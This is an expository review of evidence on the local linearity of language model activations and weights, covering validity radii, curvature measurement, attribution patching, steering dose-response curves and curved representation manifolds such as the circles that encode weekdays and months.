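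For the linear representation hypothesis, the concept distance is the best default, because the hypothesis is about what happens when a concept changes. Steering strength can often be measured in the same unit. Azizi and colleagues build a steering vector from the average difference between activations with and without a behaviour, so a strength of 1 moves an activation by the length of that average difference. They tested strengths from 0.25 to 5, and a radius large enough to include the smallest step may be much smaller than the largest step.

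### Why the quotient survives rescaling

Dividing the radius by the concept distance removes the arbitrary scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 and adjusting the next layer to keep the outputs the same makes the gradient 10 times smaller and the second derivatives 100 times smaller. The radius, 2e|w · u|/L, and the concept distance both become 10 times larger, so their quotient stays the same. In the tanh example, the radius would be 5.8 and the two concept distances would be 2 and 40.

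This matters in practice because activations differ in scale between layers. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, found that using the same target in every layer would not give a concept consistent strength. They set each layer's target as a multiple of the average difference between activations with and without the concept.

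Along the line between a concept's two activations, the quotient is the fraction of the way from one activation to the other at which the approximation breaks down. This fraction is the same under any invertible affine change, not just uniform rescaling, because such a change preserves proportions along the line and leaves the outputs there unchanged. It is therefore a property of the representation in the sense that Yao and colleagues require. The radius of a ball that includes other directions is not invariant in this way.

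A high quotient can still be uninformative. If a concept barely changes a network's activation, almost any radius will cover the distance between the two activations. The first concept in the tanh example has the better quotient, but it changes the output by only 0.197. Reports of the quotient should therefore include the size of the change in output.

### The same question about weights

A similar dispute arose over whether networks are linear in their weights. For a fixed input, a network's output is a function of its weights, and that function has a linear approximation around the initial weights. In 2018 several papers proved that networks with very many weights could fit their training data perfectly while the weights hardly moved. If the approximation held throughout training, then fitting a neural network would amount to fitting a linear model, which mathematicians understand well.

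Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, treated it as trivial that any smooth network follows nearly the same path as its linear approximation at the beginning of training. They used the term "lazy training" for the substantive, less expected case in which the two paths stay close until training stops.

To predict when this happens, they compared two effects of a small gradient step. One is the fraction by which the loss falls, and the other is the fraction by which the Jacobian changes. Training is lazy if the loss falls a lot before the Jacobian changes much. For a squared-error loss, this is the case when the following number is far below 1:

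κ = ‖y* − f(θ₀)‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖²

Here θ₀ is the initial weights, f(θ₀) the network's outputs on the data, y* the desired outputs, and Df and D²f the first and second derivatives of f with respect to the weights. The first factor divided by ‖Df‖ is roughly the distance the weights must move, so κ is a distance times a curvature divided by a slope. The activation case has the same form, because the approximation is sure to cover a concept distance D if D L/|w · u| is at most 2e. But κ starts from the change in output that training must achieve, so κ cannot be made low by changing nothing.

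For a model with one weight θ and output θ², starting at θ = 1, a target of 1.1 gives κ = 0.1 × 2/4 = 0.05. The linear approximation predicts a weight increase of 0.05, and the true increase is 0.049. If the target is 5, then κ = 2, the predicted increase is 2, and the true increase is 1.24.

Chizat and colleagues showed that the number of weights is not essential. If the initial output is zero, multiplying the output by a large constant α divides κ by α, because the weights then need to change much less. Almost any smooth model can be made lazy this way. A small κ is sufficient for laziness but not necessary.

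They then tested whether successful image classifiers are lazy, again on CIFAR-10. As they increased α, accuracy fell and then levelled off. In a second experiment with wider networks, ordinary training reached 89.7% and 91.0% test accuracy on two architectures, while the lazy versions reached 61.7% and 56.7%. They confirmed that the lazy versions were effectively linear by checking that each ReLU was active for the same inputs before and after training, which meant no input had crossed a kink. The lazy versions also fitted their own training data poorly, which the researchers traced to a numerical problem in the linear approximation. They mention a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4%, so the size of the gap depends on the design, but the best networks had clearly moved beyond the range of their initial linear approximation.

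*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) gives a stricter condition using the same quantities. It multiplies the curvature by the distance the weights must move under the linear approximation, and divides the product by the slope in the direction where the outputs respond least. If the result is at most 1/4, some set of weights close to the linear solution fits the data exactly.

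Fine-tuning starts from a trained model and may need to move its parameters much less than the original training did. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measured the error of a first-order approximation for language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the error was below 0.01 on both a sentiment task and a coin-flip task. So a model can be nearly linear over the distance covered by fine-tuning even if it was far from linear over the distance covered by its original training.

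*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) measured where the approximation breaks down in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. For each of 100 factual statements, the researchers moved the weights of one layer along the gradient of the correct answer's score and compared the actual change with the predicted one. A slope of 1 means the two changes agree on average.

| Length of the step in weight space | Slope of actual against predicted change | Share of variance explained |
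|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | over 99% |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | over 99% |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | over 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 19% |

At a tolerance of 10%, the average validity radius is therefore a little under 0.01. Whether that is enough to edit a fact depends on how far the edit has to move the weights.

These results do not directly give a radius for activations. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed that, to first order, a small change to a layer's weights acts on a given input much like adding a vector to its activation. But that vector's size and direction depend on the input, so the same weight change can move one activation far and barely move another.

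## Curvature of the map from activations to outputs

The radius within which a linear approximation is guaranteed to be accurate shrinks as the readout's curvature grows, so a claim of local linearity requires measuring that curvature. The curvature along a unit vector u is the output's second derivative in that direction, u · Hu, where H is the Hessian of the output with respect to the activation.

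The output x · y changes linearly along either axis, so its curvature in those directions is 0. Its curvature is 1 along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 and −1 along (1, −1)/√2. These two values are the Hessian's eigenvalues, and the curvature in every other direction lies between them. A researcher who checked only the two axes would wrongly conclude that the function is linear.

For a layer with 4,096 neurons, the Hessian has almost 17 million entries, but researchers rarely need them all. The product Hu is the rate at which the gradient changes as the activation moves along u. Researchers can estimate it by computing the gradient at two nearby points along u, one on each side of the activation, and dividing the difference by the distance between the points. The Lanczos algorithm computes this product for a series of directions and uses the results to estimate the Hessian's extreme eigenvalues.

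All of these are derivatives at one point. A dose-response curve plots the output against the steering strength, so it covers finite distances. The gap between the curve and its tangent at zero is the remainder of the linear approximation.

### The steering Hessian

Azizi and colleagues used the Lanczos method to estimate the steering Hessian in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their output is a loss, the negative log-probability of a word that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The steering Hessian contains the second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector, averaged over 12 prompts. They estimated it for four behaviours at three layers of each model, for 36 conditions in total.

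A Hessian's condition number is the size of its largest eigenvalue divided by the size of its smallest. The condition numbers ranged from 50, for sentiment in a middle layer of Qwen, to 3,727, for sycophancy in layer 16 of Llama.

Steering vectors lie mostly outside the directions in which the loss curves most. The 15 most curved directions held 1–5% of a steering vector's squared length, compared with about 0.4% for a random vector. Removing that part barely changes the steering vector's direction (the cosine stays above 0.974), but it lowers the upper bound on the curvature along the vector by a factor of 1.7 to 12. In one condition, the most curved directions and the directions in which activations vary most overlapped no more than two random sets would, so the spread of activations is a poor guide to where the loss curves.

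The condition numbers are rough estimates. Forty Lanczos steps cannot find all the eigenvalues of a matrix with thousands of them, and further steps tend to find smaller ones, which raises the estimate. In one condition it rose from 766 with 20 steps to 1,488 with 80.

A condition number is a ratio of curvatures, so it cannot determine the validity radius. Dividing the whole Hessian by a million would make the loss almost perfectly linear but leave the condition number unchanged. The measurement also doesn't cover the concept distance. Azizi and colleagues evaluate the Hessian at a strength of 1, one average difference away from the original activation, but they compare gradients only 0.01 to either side of that point.

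### Curvature that comes from the loss

The steering Hessian combines two kinds of curvature. Let z be the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, and let J be their Jacobian with respect to the activation. For one prompt at a strength of 1, the chain rule gives

Hessian of the loss = Jᵀ C J + Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂zⱼ) Hⱼ

C contains the second derivatives of the loss ℓ with respect to the logits, and Hⱼ is the Hessian of the j-th logit. The first term, the Gauss-Newton term, combines the network's slope with the curvature of the loss, and the second contains the network's curvature. If the logits are exactly linear in the activation, every Hⱼ is zero and the second term vanishes, but the first generally does not.

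Suppose there are only two possible next words and the log-odds of the desired one equal the steering strength. The log-odds are then perfectly linear, but the probability and the loss are not:

| Steering strength | Log-odds | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At strength 0 the loss has a slope of −0.5, so the linear approximation predicts a fall of 1 between strength 0 and strength 2. The loss falls by only 0.57. A fall of 1 would make it negative, which is impossible.

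In this example the loss curves along one direction but not in the directions perpendicular to it, so its condition number is infinite. A high condition number is therefore no evidence against linear logits. The same is true at a language model's last layer, where the architecture makes the log-odds linear and all of the loss's curvature comes from the first term.

Azizi and colleagues state that the first term typically dominates. If so, most of the curvature they measured comes from the loss and would exist even if the network were linear. They attribute unreliable steering to a Jacobian that varies erratically between inputs. Such variation would be a nonlinearity in the network, but the size of the first term can't be used to detect it, because that term contains only the Jacobian at each input and not its rate of change. Researchers can measure the network's own curvature by differentiating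 the logits directly. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) does this to bound how far a steering vector can shift the model's output probabilities, using the logits' Jacobian and their second derivatives along the vector.

Any claim that a readout is linear has to name the output, because the same steering can be linear in the logits but not in the probabilities. In a simplified model, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that steering shifts the logits in proportion to its strength, but multiplies each word's probability by a factor exponential in the strength, before renormalising.

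### Replacing one real activation with another

Activation patching takes a component's activation from one input and inserts it into the model's run on another, to see how the output changes. If the inputs are a counterfactual pair, this moves the activation by exactly that pair's concept distance for the component. The method is accurate but slow, because each component needs its own run. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a first-order estimate, the gradient multiplied by the difference between the two activations. Its errors relative to activation patching therefore show whether the linear approximation holds between two real activations.

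In an early test, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. In the most extreme case, the output levelled off between the two activations, so the slope at the start predicted too large a change. The method could still help to find important connections, as the title suggests, because that requires a useful ranking, not accurate sizes.

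*AtP* (2024) traced another failure to attention. The softmax function turns scores into each word's share of attention, and it is nearly flat when one share is close to 1. Suppose there are only two words and the first scores 6 higher, so it receives 99.8% of the attention. If patching makes it score 6 lower instead, its share falls to 0.2%, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 3 percentage points. The paper fixes this by recomputing the softmax exactly and linearising only the rest of the model, which greatly reduced the number of important components the method missed.

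Experiments on GPT-2 in 2024 also found flat regions around real activations, where small movements barely changed the output. A gradient measured inside such a region predicts little change at any distance, so it fails for concepts whose next value lies beyond the region's edge.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) later measured the error along the actual replacement δ, splitting it into a quadratic part, ½ δ · Hδ, and a smaller cubic remainder. The quadratic part takes one Hessian-vector product to compute. Correcting for it works only if the third derivatives are small enough, and in the attention example they are not. The corrected prediction there is a fall of 21 percentage points, while the true fall is 99.5.

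Another option is to take the gradient halfway between the two activations. For the function h², a step from 1 to 3 raises the output by 8. The slope at the start predicts a rise of 4, while the slope at the midpoint predicts 8, because the second-order errors on either side cancel. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that midpoint gradients came close to the true effect of patching. In the same experiments, freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect, so saturated attention could do little to distort the estimate. But a midpoint gradient can get the total change right even when the function is curved between the two activations. Halfway through the step from 1 to 3, h² has risen by 3, whereas a straight line between the same endpoints would have risen by 4.

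The paper notes that a 2025 list of open problems still included whether the first-order approximation is adequate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tries to learn the errors from a few exact patches and reuse them for other components or prompts, which can only work if the errors follow a pattern.

### Moving single neurons

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted the activation of one neuron at a time in seven language models and recorded the probability of the correct answer to a factual prompt, such as "Tokyo" for the capital of Japan. They called a neuron linear if the correlation between the shift and the change in probability had an absolute value of at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. By this standard, 92–97% of randomly chosen neurons were linear in six of the models, and 65% were in Qwen2.5-7B.

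A correlation of 0.95 is a loose standard for linearity. The function h + 0.3h² meets it between −2 and 2, but its linear approximation around 0 is off by 60% of the predicted change at both ends.

The researchers explain the linearity by Taylor expansion. It was stronger in larger models, where each neuron matters less, and weaker when they shifted neurons further or shifted more of them at once. When they shifted 4,096 neurons by up to 0.5 each, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still at least 0.7 in the two models they tested. For shifts of up to 2, it fell to somewhat above 0.5 in Llama2-7B.

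If Taylor expansion accounts for the linearity, the slope fitted to the shifts should equal the ordinary gradient. Their sizes matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.96. But predicting the slope's sign also required the sign of the neuron's activation, and a first-order approximation doesn't explain why.

Zhao and colleagues also tested shifts of up to 10, which covers most of the values a single neuron takes. A change of concept normally moves many neurons together, so this range is not the concept distance. Even if the output were exactly linear in each neuron separately, it could curve when they move together, as x · y does.

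### From weight changes to steering vectors

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) derived steering vectors from fine-tuning. They trained adapters, which are small sets of weight changes, to make a model use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language. A layer's activation is a function of the adapter's strength s, which runs from 0 for the original model to 1 for the full change. They can add the derivative of this function at s = 0 to the activation as a steering vector.

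The remainder is at most s²/2 times the sum, over the activation's components, of each component's largest second derivative along the path. These are second derivatives of the map from weights to activations, but they bound the remainder in the same way as those of the readout.

The derivative differs from prompt to prompt, so Kunda and colleagues average it to obtain one fixed vector. They separately bound the error this adds, proving that the derivative's mean squared deviation from the average is at most R²Q²/2, where R is the largest distance between two activations in the sample and Q is an upper limit on how fast the derivative changes between activations. A fixed vector therefore requires both a small remainder on each prompt and a derivative that stays similar across prompts.

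They tested the vectors by how often the model's responses showed the requested styles, alone and in combination:

| Model | Full weight changes | First-order vectors at all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.4% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 34.3% |

The vectors kept most of the effect in Qwen and about half of it in the other two models. For analogies in Mistral, the rate fell from 76% to 0.3%. The strength goes up to 1, so the test covers the full change in behaviour, which is the nearest equivalent here to a concept distance. But because the test compares behaviour rather than activations, it cannot separate the remainder from the error caused by averaging over prompts.

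The researchers also developed a method that penalises second derivatives when combining adapters. With vectors at a single layer, it raised the average rate from 42.6% to 46.4%. The gain was 9.3 percentage points in Qwen, 1.8 in Mistral and 0.2 in Gemma. The method also adds trained correction terms, so lower curvature may not account for all of the improvement.

### Dose-response curves

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a linear response over the concept distance. The researchers asked language models whether they would say various statements and measured the probability of the answer that matched a given personality. Their steering vector is the difference between the average activations with and without the personality, so steering at strength 1 adds that difference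 once.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose roughly linearly between strengths of −1 and 1 and then tapered off, as it would if the log-odds were linear. The log-odds were approximately linear from −3 to 3 on three of the datasets and from −1.5 to 1.5 on two others. Measured in units of the average difference, the linear range therefore covers the concept distance and is three times as long on three datasets, but individual pairs can lie further apart than the average.

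The pattern did not hold beyond this range. At large strengths (the experiments went up to 10), the probability moved towards 0.5, the value for random answers, even when the prompt contained many examples of the personality.

Bigelow and colleagues also fitted a formula in which the log-odds are linear in the strength, plus a term for the number of examples in the prompt. Its predictions for strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities. The formula predicts well, but errors in the log-odds barely change probabilities that are near 0 or 1. Log-odds of 4 and 6, for instance, give probabilities of 0.982 and 0.998.

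Averaging can also make a response look straighter than it is. The researchers fitted averages over 100 prompts. If steering has an effect only at positive strengths for half the prompts and only at negative strengths for the other half, each prompt's response has a kink at zero, but the average can be a straight line. The results also come from the layer where steering worked best, and steering had no clear effect in one other model, phi-4-mini.

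Many studies reduce the whole curve to one slope. Braun fits a line to the average logit difference at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. This range covers the concept distance if the vector keeps the length of the average activation difference. Any fitted line has a slope, so the slope alone is not evidence that the response is linear. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) checks the fit. For Llama-3.1-8B, R² was above 0.97 for care, fairness and sanctity, and at least 0.90 for all five moral values in the study. An R² of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, the same loose standard that h + 0.3h² meets.

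The slope of trait strength against the steering coefficient can depend heavily on the range of coefficients tested. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that the desired trait peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then weakened, while the text became steadily less coherent. For most personas, the slope over the whole range was negative even though mild steering had strengthened the trait. A coefficient multiplies a vector whose length depends on how the researchers built it, so coefficients must be converted into units of the concept distance before a good fit or the position of a peak can show that the linear range covers that distance.

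*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fitted dose-response curves and rejected a proportional, linear response. It therefore compares steering in chat and in agent tasks by measuring how far one curve has to shift along the strength axis to match the other. A ratio of the two slopes would change with the strength and become useless once a response neared its ceiling.

### Validity decay

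Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer an explanation for the breakdown at high strengths. They tested steering vectors, adapters and direct weight changes in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured preference and utility. Preference is the log-odds of an answer that shows the concept against one that shows its opposite. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of these answers rather than something incoherent or off-topic.

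Preference changed roughly linearly at low strengths, then levelled off. Over the same steps, utility fell in both directions from a peak near zero strength, where its slope was zero.

Their explanation is that steering moves an activation away from the activation manifold, the region where activations for ordinary text lie, and that later layers process it less reliably there. They represent this with a validity factor, which for positive strengths m is

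D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/c)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is closest to the manifold, while c and p control how quickly validity falls. Preference is modeled as a straight line in m multiplied by D(m), plus a constant. While D is close to 1, the response is nearly linear. If p = 1, D has fallen by 10% once m is √c/3 from m₀. If p is above ½, D shrinks faster than the line grows at very large strengths, and preference approaches the constant.

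The formula fits well, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But it has nine parameters for each preference curve, including separate values of m₀, c and p for positive and negative strengths. The strengths mostly multiply vectors and weight changes whose size is set by training, so a linear range in these units does not show whether the approximation holds over the concept distance.

A good fit also does not establish the cause. Xu and colleagues infer the loss of validity from the outputs and do not measure how far the steered activations are from the manifold. A tanh readout would produce the same linear start, bend and plateau in preference regardless of where the ordinary activations lay. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to locate the manifold and check whether responses bend where the steered activations leave it.

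## Curvature of the set of activations

A concept's activation manifold is the curve or surface that the activations for its values lie on or near. Its shape depends on the encoding map, not the readout, so it can be curved even if every output is exactly linear in the activation.

### Tangent spaces, curvature and reach

The tangent space at a point on the manifold is the flat space that best fits the manifold near that point. It is a line for a curve and a plane for a surface. Extrinsic curvature is the rate at which the tangent space turns as one moves along the manifold. A circle of radius R has curvature 1/R everywhere, and R is its radius of curvature.

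"Extrinsic" means relative to the surrounding space. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube leaves all distances along the paper unchanged, so measurements along the paper would still show it as flat. But the tube is curved in the surrounding space, and this is the relevant kind of curvature here because the linear representation hypothesis is about straight lines in activation space.

Curvature describes what happens close to one point, so it misses folds. A hairpin with two long, straight arms 0.1 apart has zero curvature along each arm, yet a sideways step of 0.1 from one arm lands on the other, where the concept may have a very different value. The reach, which accounts for both bends and folds, is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. A straight line has infinite reach. A circle of radius R has reach R, because its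 centre is equally close to every point on it. The hairpin's reach is at most 0.05, because a point midway between the arms has two nearest points. *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (2017) shows that either an area of high curvature or a bottleneck like the hairpin's always determines the reach.

The reach limits how far the manifold can stray from its tangent space. For two points x and x′ on the manifold, *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (2020) gives the bound

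distance from x′ to the tangent space at x ≤ ‖x′ − x‖² / (2 × reach)

This bound is the counterpart of the bound L r²/2 for readouts. The error, as a fraction of the distance between the two points, is at most that distance divided by twice the reach. It therefore stays within 10% when the points are no more than a fifth of the reach apart. On a circle, the error equals the bound.

### Telling curvature from noise

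In practice, researchers have a finite number of activations that scatter around the manifold. This scatter, or noise, includes all effects of the text on the activation that are unrelated to the concept.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. Local PCA uses only the points within a distance r of a chosen point, and its leading directions estimate the manifold's tangent space there. Kaslovsky and Meyer (2011), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation*, worked out how to choose r. If r is smaller than the noise, the estimated directions are random. If r is close to the radius of curvature, the bend in the manifold distorts the estimate. A usable r has to lie between the noise level and the radius of curvature.

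Take the curve y = x²/2, whose radius of curvature is 1 at its lowest point. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate, and the sample covers x evenly from −r to r. The standard deviations are then:

| r | Along the tangent | From curvature | From noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.0015 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.013 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

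Doubling r doubles the spread along the tangent, quadruples the spread from curvature and leaves the noise unchanged. Only the tangent direction stands out at r = 0.1, but the curvature is also visible at r = 1. A researcher can therefore repeat local PCA at several scales and classify each direction by how fast its spread grows with r. *LatentGandr* (2026) illustrates this with 100 directions, of which nine belong to the manifold, one reflects its curvature and 90 are noise. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) describes a further check, measuring how much the estimated tangent space changes from one scale to the next.

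*Manifold Hypothesis* points out that subtracting an estimate of the noise can leave a bias. Noise moves some points into the neighbourhood and others out of it, so the noise among the selected points is not typical.

Sometimes no scale works. Kaslovsky and Meyer derive a "geometric uncertainty principle" that limits the product of the noise variance and a measure of squared curvature. For a d-dimensional manifold in a D-dimensional space, that product must be below

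(d + 4) / (2(√d + √(D − d)))

For a curve, the limit is 0.63 in 10 dimensions, 0.28 in 64 and 0.04 in 4,096. This decrease is one reason to project activations onto a smaller subspace before measuring their shape.

### The circles of weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), the revised version of their paper on weekdays, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. The researchers grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and plotted the part of the activations each group accounted for. In GPT-2, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and the plot for another showed the months.

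They then tested whether models use such circles to answer prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so the circle is part of how these models compute the answer.

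Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (0, 0) and the tangent there along the first axis. The arc from Monday to Tuesday has length 2π/7, or about 0.898, so a step of that length along the tangent ends at (0.898, 0). Tuesday is at (0.782, 0.377), so the step misses it by 0.394, which is 45% of the straight-line distance between the two days (0.868). Changing the step's length could reduce the error only to 43%, because Tuesday is 0.377 from the tangent line. With twelve evenly spaced months, a step as long as the arc between adjacent months misses the next month by 26% of the straight-line distance between them.

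| Values ahead | Weekdays: miss | Weekdays: arc ÷ straight line | Months: miss | Months: arc ÷ straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1.03 | 26% | 1.01 |
| 2 | 94% | 1.15 | 53% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 151% | 1.38 | 81% | 1.11 |

The circle is smooth, so its tangent approximates it well over short distances. At a tolerance of 10%, the validity radius is about 0.2. But the nearest other day is 0.87 away, so the approximation fails before it reaches any other value of the concept. This depends on the spacing as much as on the curvature. With 32 evenly spaced values on the same circle, the error at the nearest value would be just under 10%, and with 365 it would be under 1%.

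Local PCA cannot recover the tangent for weekdays. A small neighbourhood around Monday contains only Monday in different contexts, so its spread reflects differences between those contexts. The smallest neighbourhood that includes Sunday and Tuesday is already strongly curved. Across those three days, the spread from curvature is 28% of the spread along the tangent.

A circle lies in a plane, so a two-dimensional linear subspace can hold all seven days, but "one day later" still has no constant direction in that plane. The real shapes are less regular than a circle. Engels and colleagues note that the first principal component tracks the feature's intensity, which makes the structure more like a cone. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* shows that the weekday and month loops in Mistral also bend through a third component, which is not visible in the usual view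 from above. These extra bends do not make the loop straighter on average, because any smooth closed curve turns through at least 360 degrees in total. Over seven steps, that is an average of at least 51 degrees per step.

### Distance ratios

Another way to measure curvature is to divide the distance between two points along the manifold by the straight-line distance between them. The ratio is 1 if the manifold is straight between the points and larger if it bends. The largest ratio over all pairs is called the manifold's distortion. *On the Reconstruction of Geodesic Subspaces* (2018) takes this notion from the mathematician Mikhail Gromov. A circle has a distortion of π/2, or about 1.57, which is the ratio for opposite points.

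A ratio near 1 does not guarantee that a linear approximation reaches the next value. Between Monday and Tuesday the ratio is only 1.03, but the tangent step misses by 45%. For a short arc of θ radians, the ratio exceeds 1 by about θ²/24, while the miss is about θ/2.

Noise can also raise the ratio without any curvature. Suppose points lie along a straight line at a spacing of 1, alternately 0.5 above it and 0.5 below it. A path through all of them is 1.41 times as long as the line. If the spacing falls to 0.5, the ratio rises to 2.24, so collecting more data increases the error. Noise can also lower the ratio. A common way to estimate distance along a manifold is to link each point to its nearest neighbours and find the shortest path through the links. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds* warns that a stray link between distant parts of the manifold creates a shortcut that can cause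 enormous errors.

*Curveball Steering* reports distance ratios for activations related to four concepts: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown). For each concept, the researchers trained several autoencoders, which use an encoder to compress an activation into a few coordinates and a decoder to reconstruct the activation from them. They then used the decoders to find the shortest path between the points in each of 500 random pairs per concept, and divided its length by the straight-line distance between the points' coordinates. Many ratios were well above 1, and their distribution differed between concepts. The paper presents this as evidence against a linear geometry.

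But this ratio can exceed 1 for flat data, because the path is measured in activation space, after decoding, while the straight-line distance is measured in the compressed coordinates. A decoder that multiplies every coordinate by 3 keeps straight lines straight but gives a ratio of 3 for every pair. If it triples one coordinate and leaves another unchanged, the ratios range from 1 to 3, so differences in the ratio between pairs are not evidence of curvature either. To detect bending, both lengths have to be measured in activation space.

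The paper also does not compare its ratios with those of flat but noisy data. Its path length includes changes in the decoder's estimate of the noise and grows where the autoencoders disagree, so noise could raise the ratio even without curvature. The researchers tested artificial data on spheres and found that the ratio rose with curvature. But they varied the curvature from 0.1 to 20 while keeping the noise at 0.01, so the test shows that curvature can raise the ratio without ruling out other causes. A proper control would use flat data with the same scale, noise and sample size as the activations.

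### Steering along a curved path

The steering method in *Curveball Steering* does not depend on these ratios. It uses polynomial kernel PCA, which in effect adds products of the activation's coordinates, such as squares, before finding the main directions. A straight step in the new coordinates corresponds to a curved path in activation space. *Curveball Steering* compares this method with an ordinary steering vector in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. For the first four concepts below, the numbers are the largest increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. For the last four, they are the increase in a score from 0 to 100 that another language model assigned.

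| Concept | Llama: curved | Llama: linear | Phi: curved | Phi: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

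The curved method did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in 5 and equally well in 1. Some gains were very large, but so was the loss for rudeness in Llama.

The gains are not clear evidence that the activations lie on a curved manifold, because the method also lets the direction and length of the step depend on the input. That flexibility could help if the readout were curved, or if the activations formed several flat clusters that each needed a different vector. On artificial spheres of known curvature, the two methods performed similarly at a curvature below 2, but above about 8, linear steering pushed points far off the surface. This supports the proposed mechanism, but no comparable measurement of curvature exists for the language models.

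Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted curves to activations. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They took activations from layer 28, reduced them to 64 dimensions with PCA and averaged the activations for each correct answer. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the averages. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.

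They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a probability distribution over the possible answers, plus one category for all other words. When the model answers Monday, for example, most of the remaining probability goes to Sunday and Tuesday, so the outputs also form a loop. Distances along the output curve correlated much more strongly with distances along the activation curve than with straight-line distances between activations.

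They then steered from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and recorded how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. They call the total an energy, and a lower value means more natural outputs.

| Task | Correlation: along the curve | Correlation: straight line | Energy: along the curve | Energy: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
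| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The most likely answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday along the curve, whereas probability jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the research company Goodfire's summary of the work, adds that the straight line produced words that were not weekdays.

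Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is then only 0.22 from the centre. Suppose also that each day's score is a linear function of the activation and is highest on the circle at that day's position. Near the centre, all seven scores are almost equal, and an unrelated word can score higher than any of them. Strange outputs can therefore occur on the straight path even if every score is read out linearly.

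Two features of the experiment limit what the energies show. Linear steering replaced the whole activation with a point on the line, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 fitted components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, so some of the difference may come from the information that linear steering erased. The curve also passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday on its way to Thursday, but so would a chain of straight segments from day to day. On the ideal circle, such a segment is never more than 0.1 from the arc. The results therefore show that one straight line across the week works badly, but not that a smooth curve works better than seven short lines.

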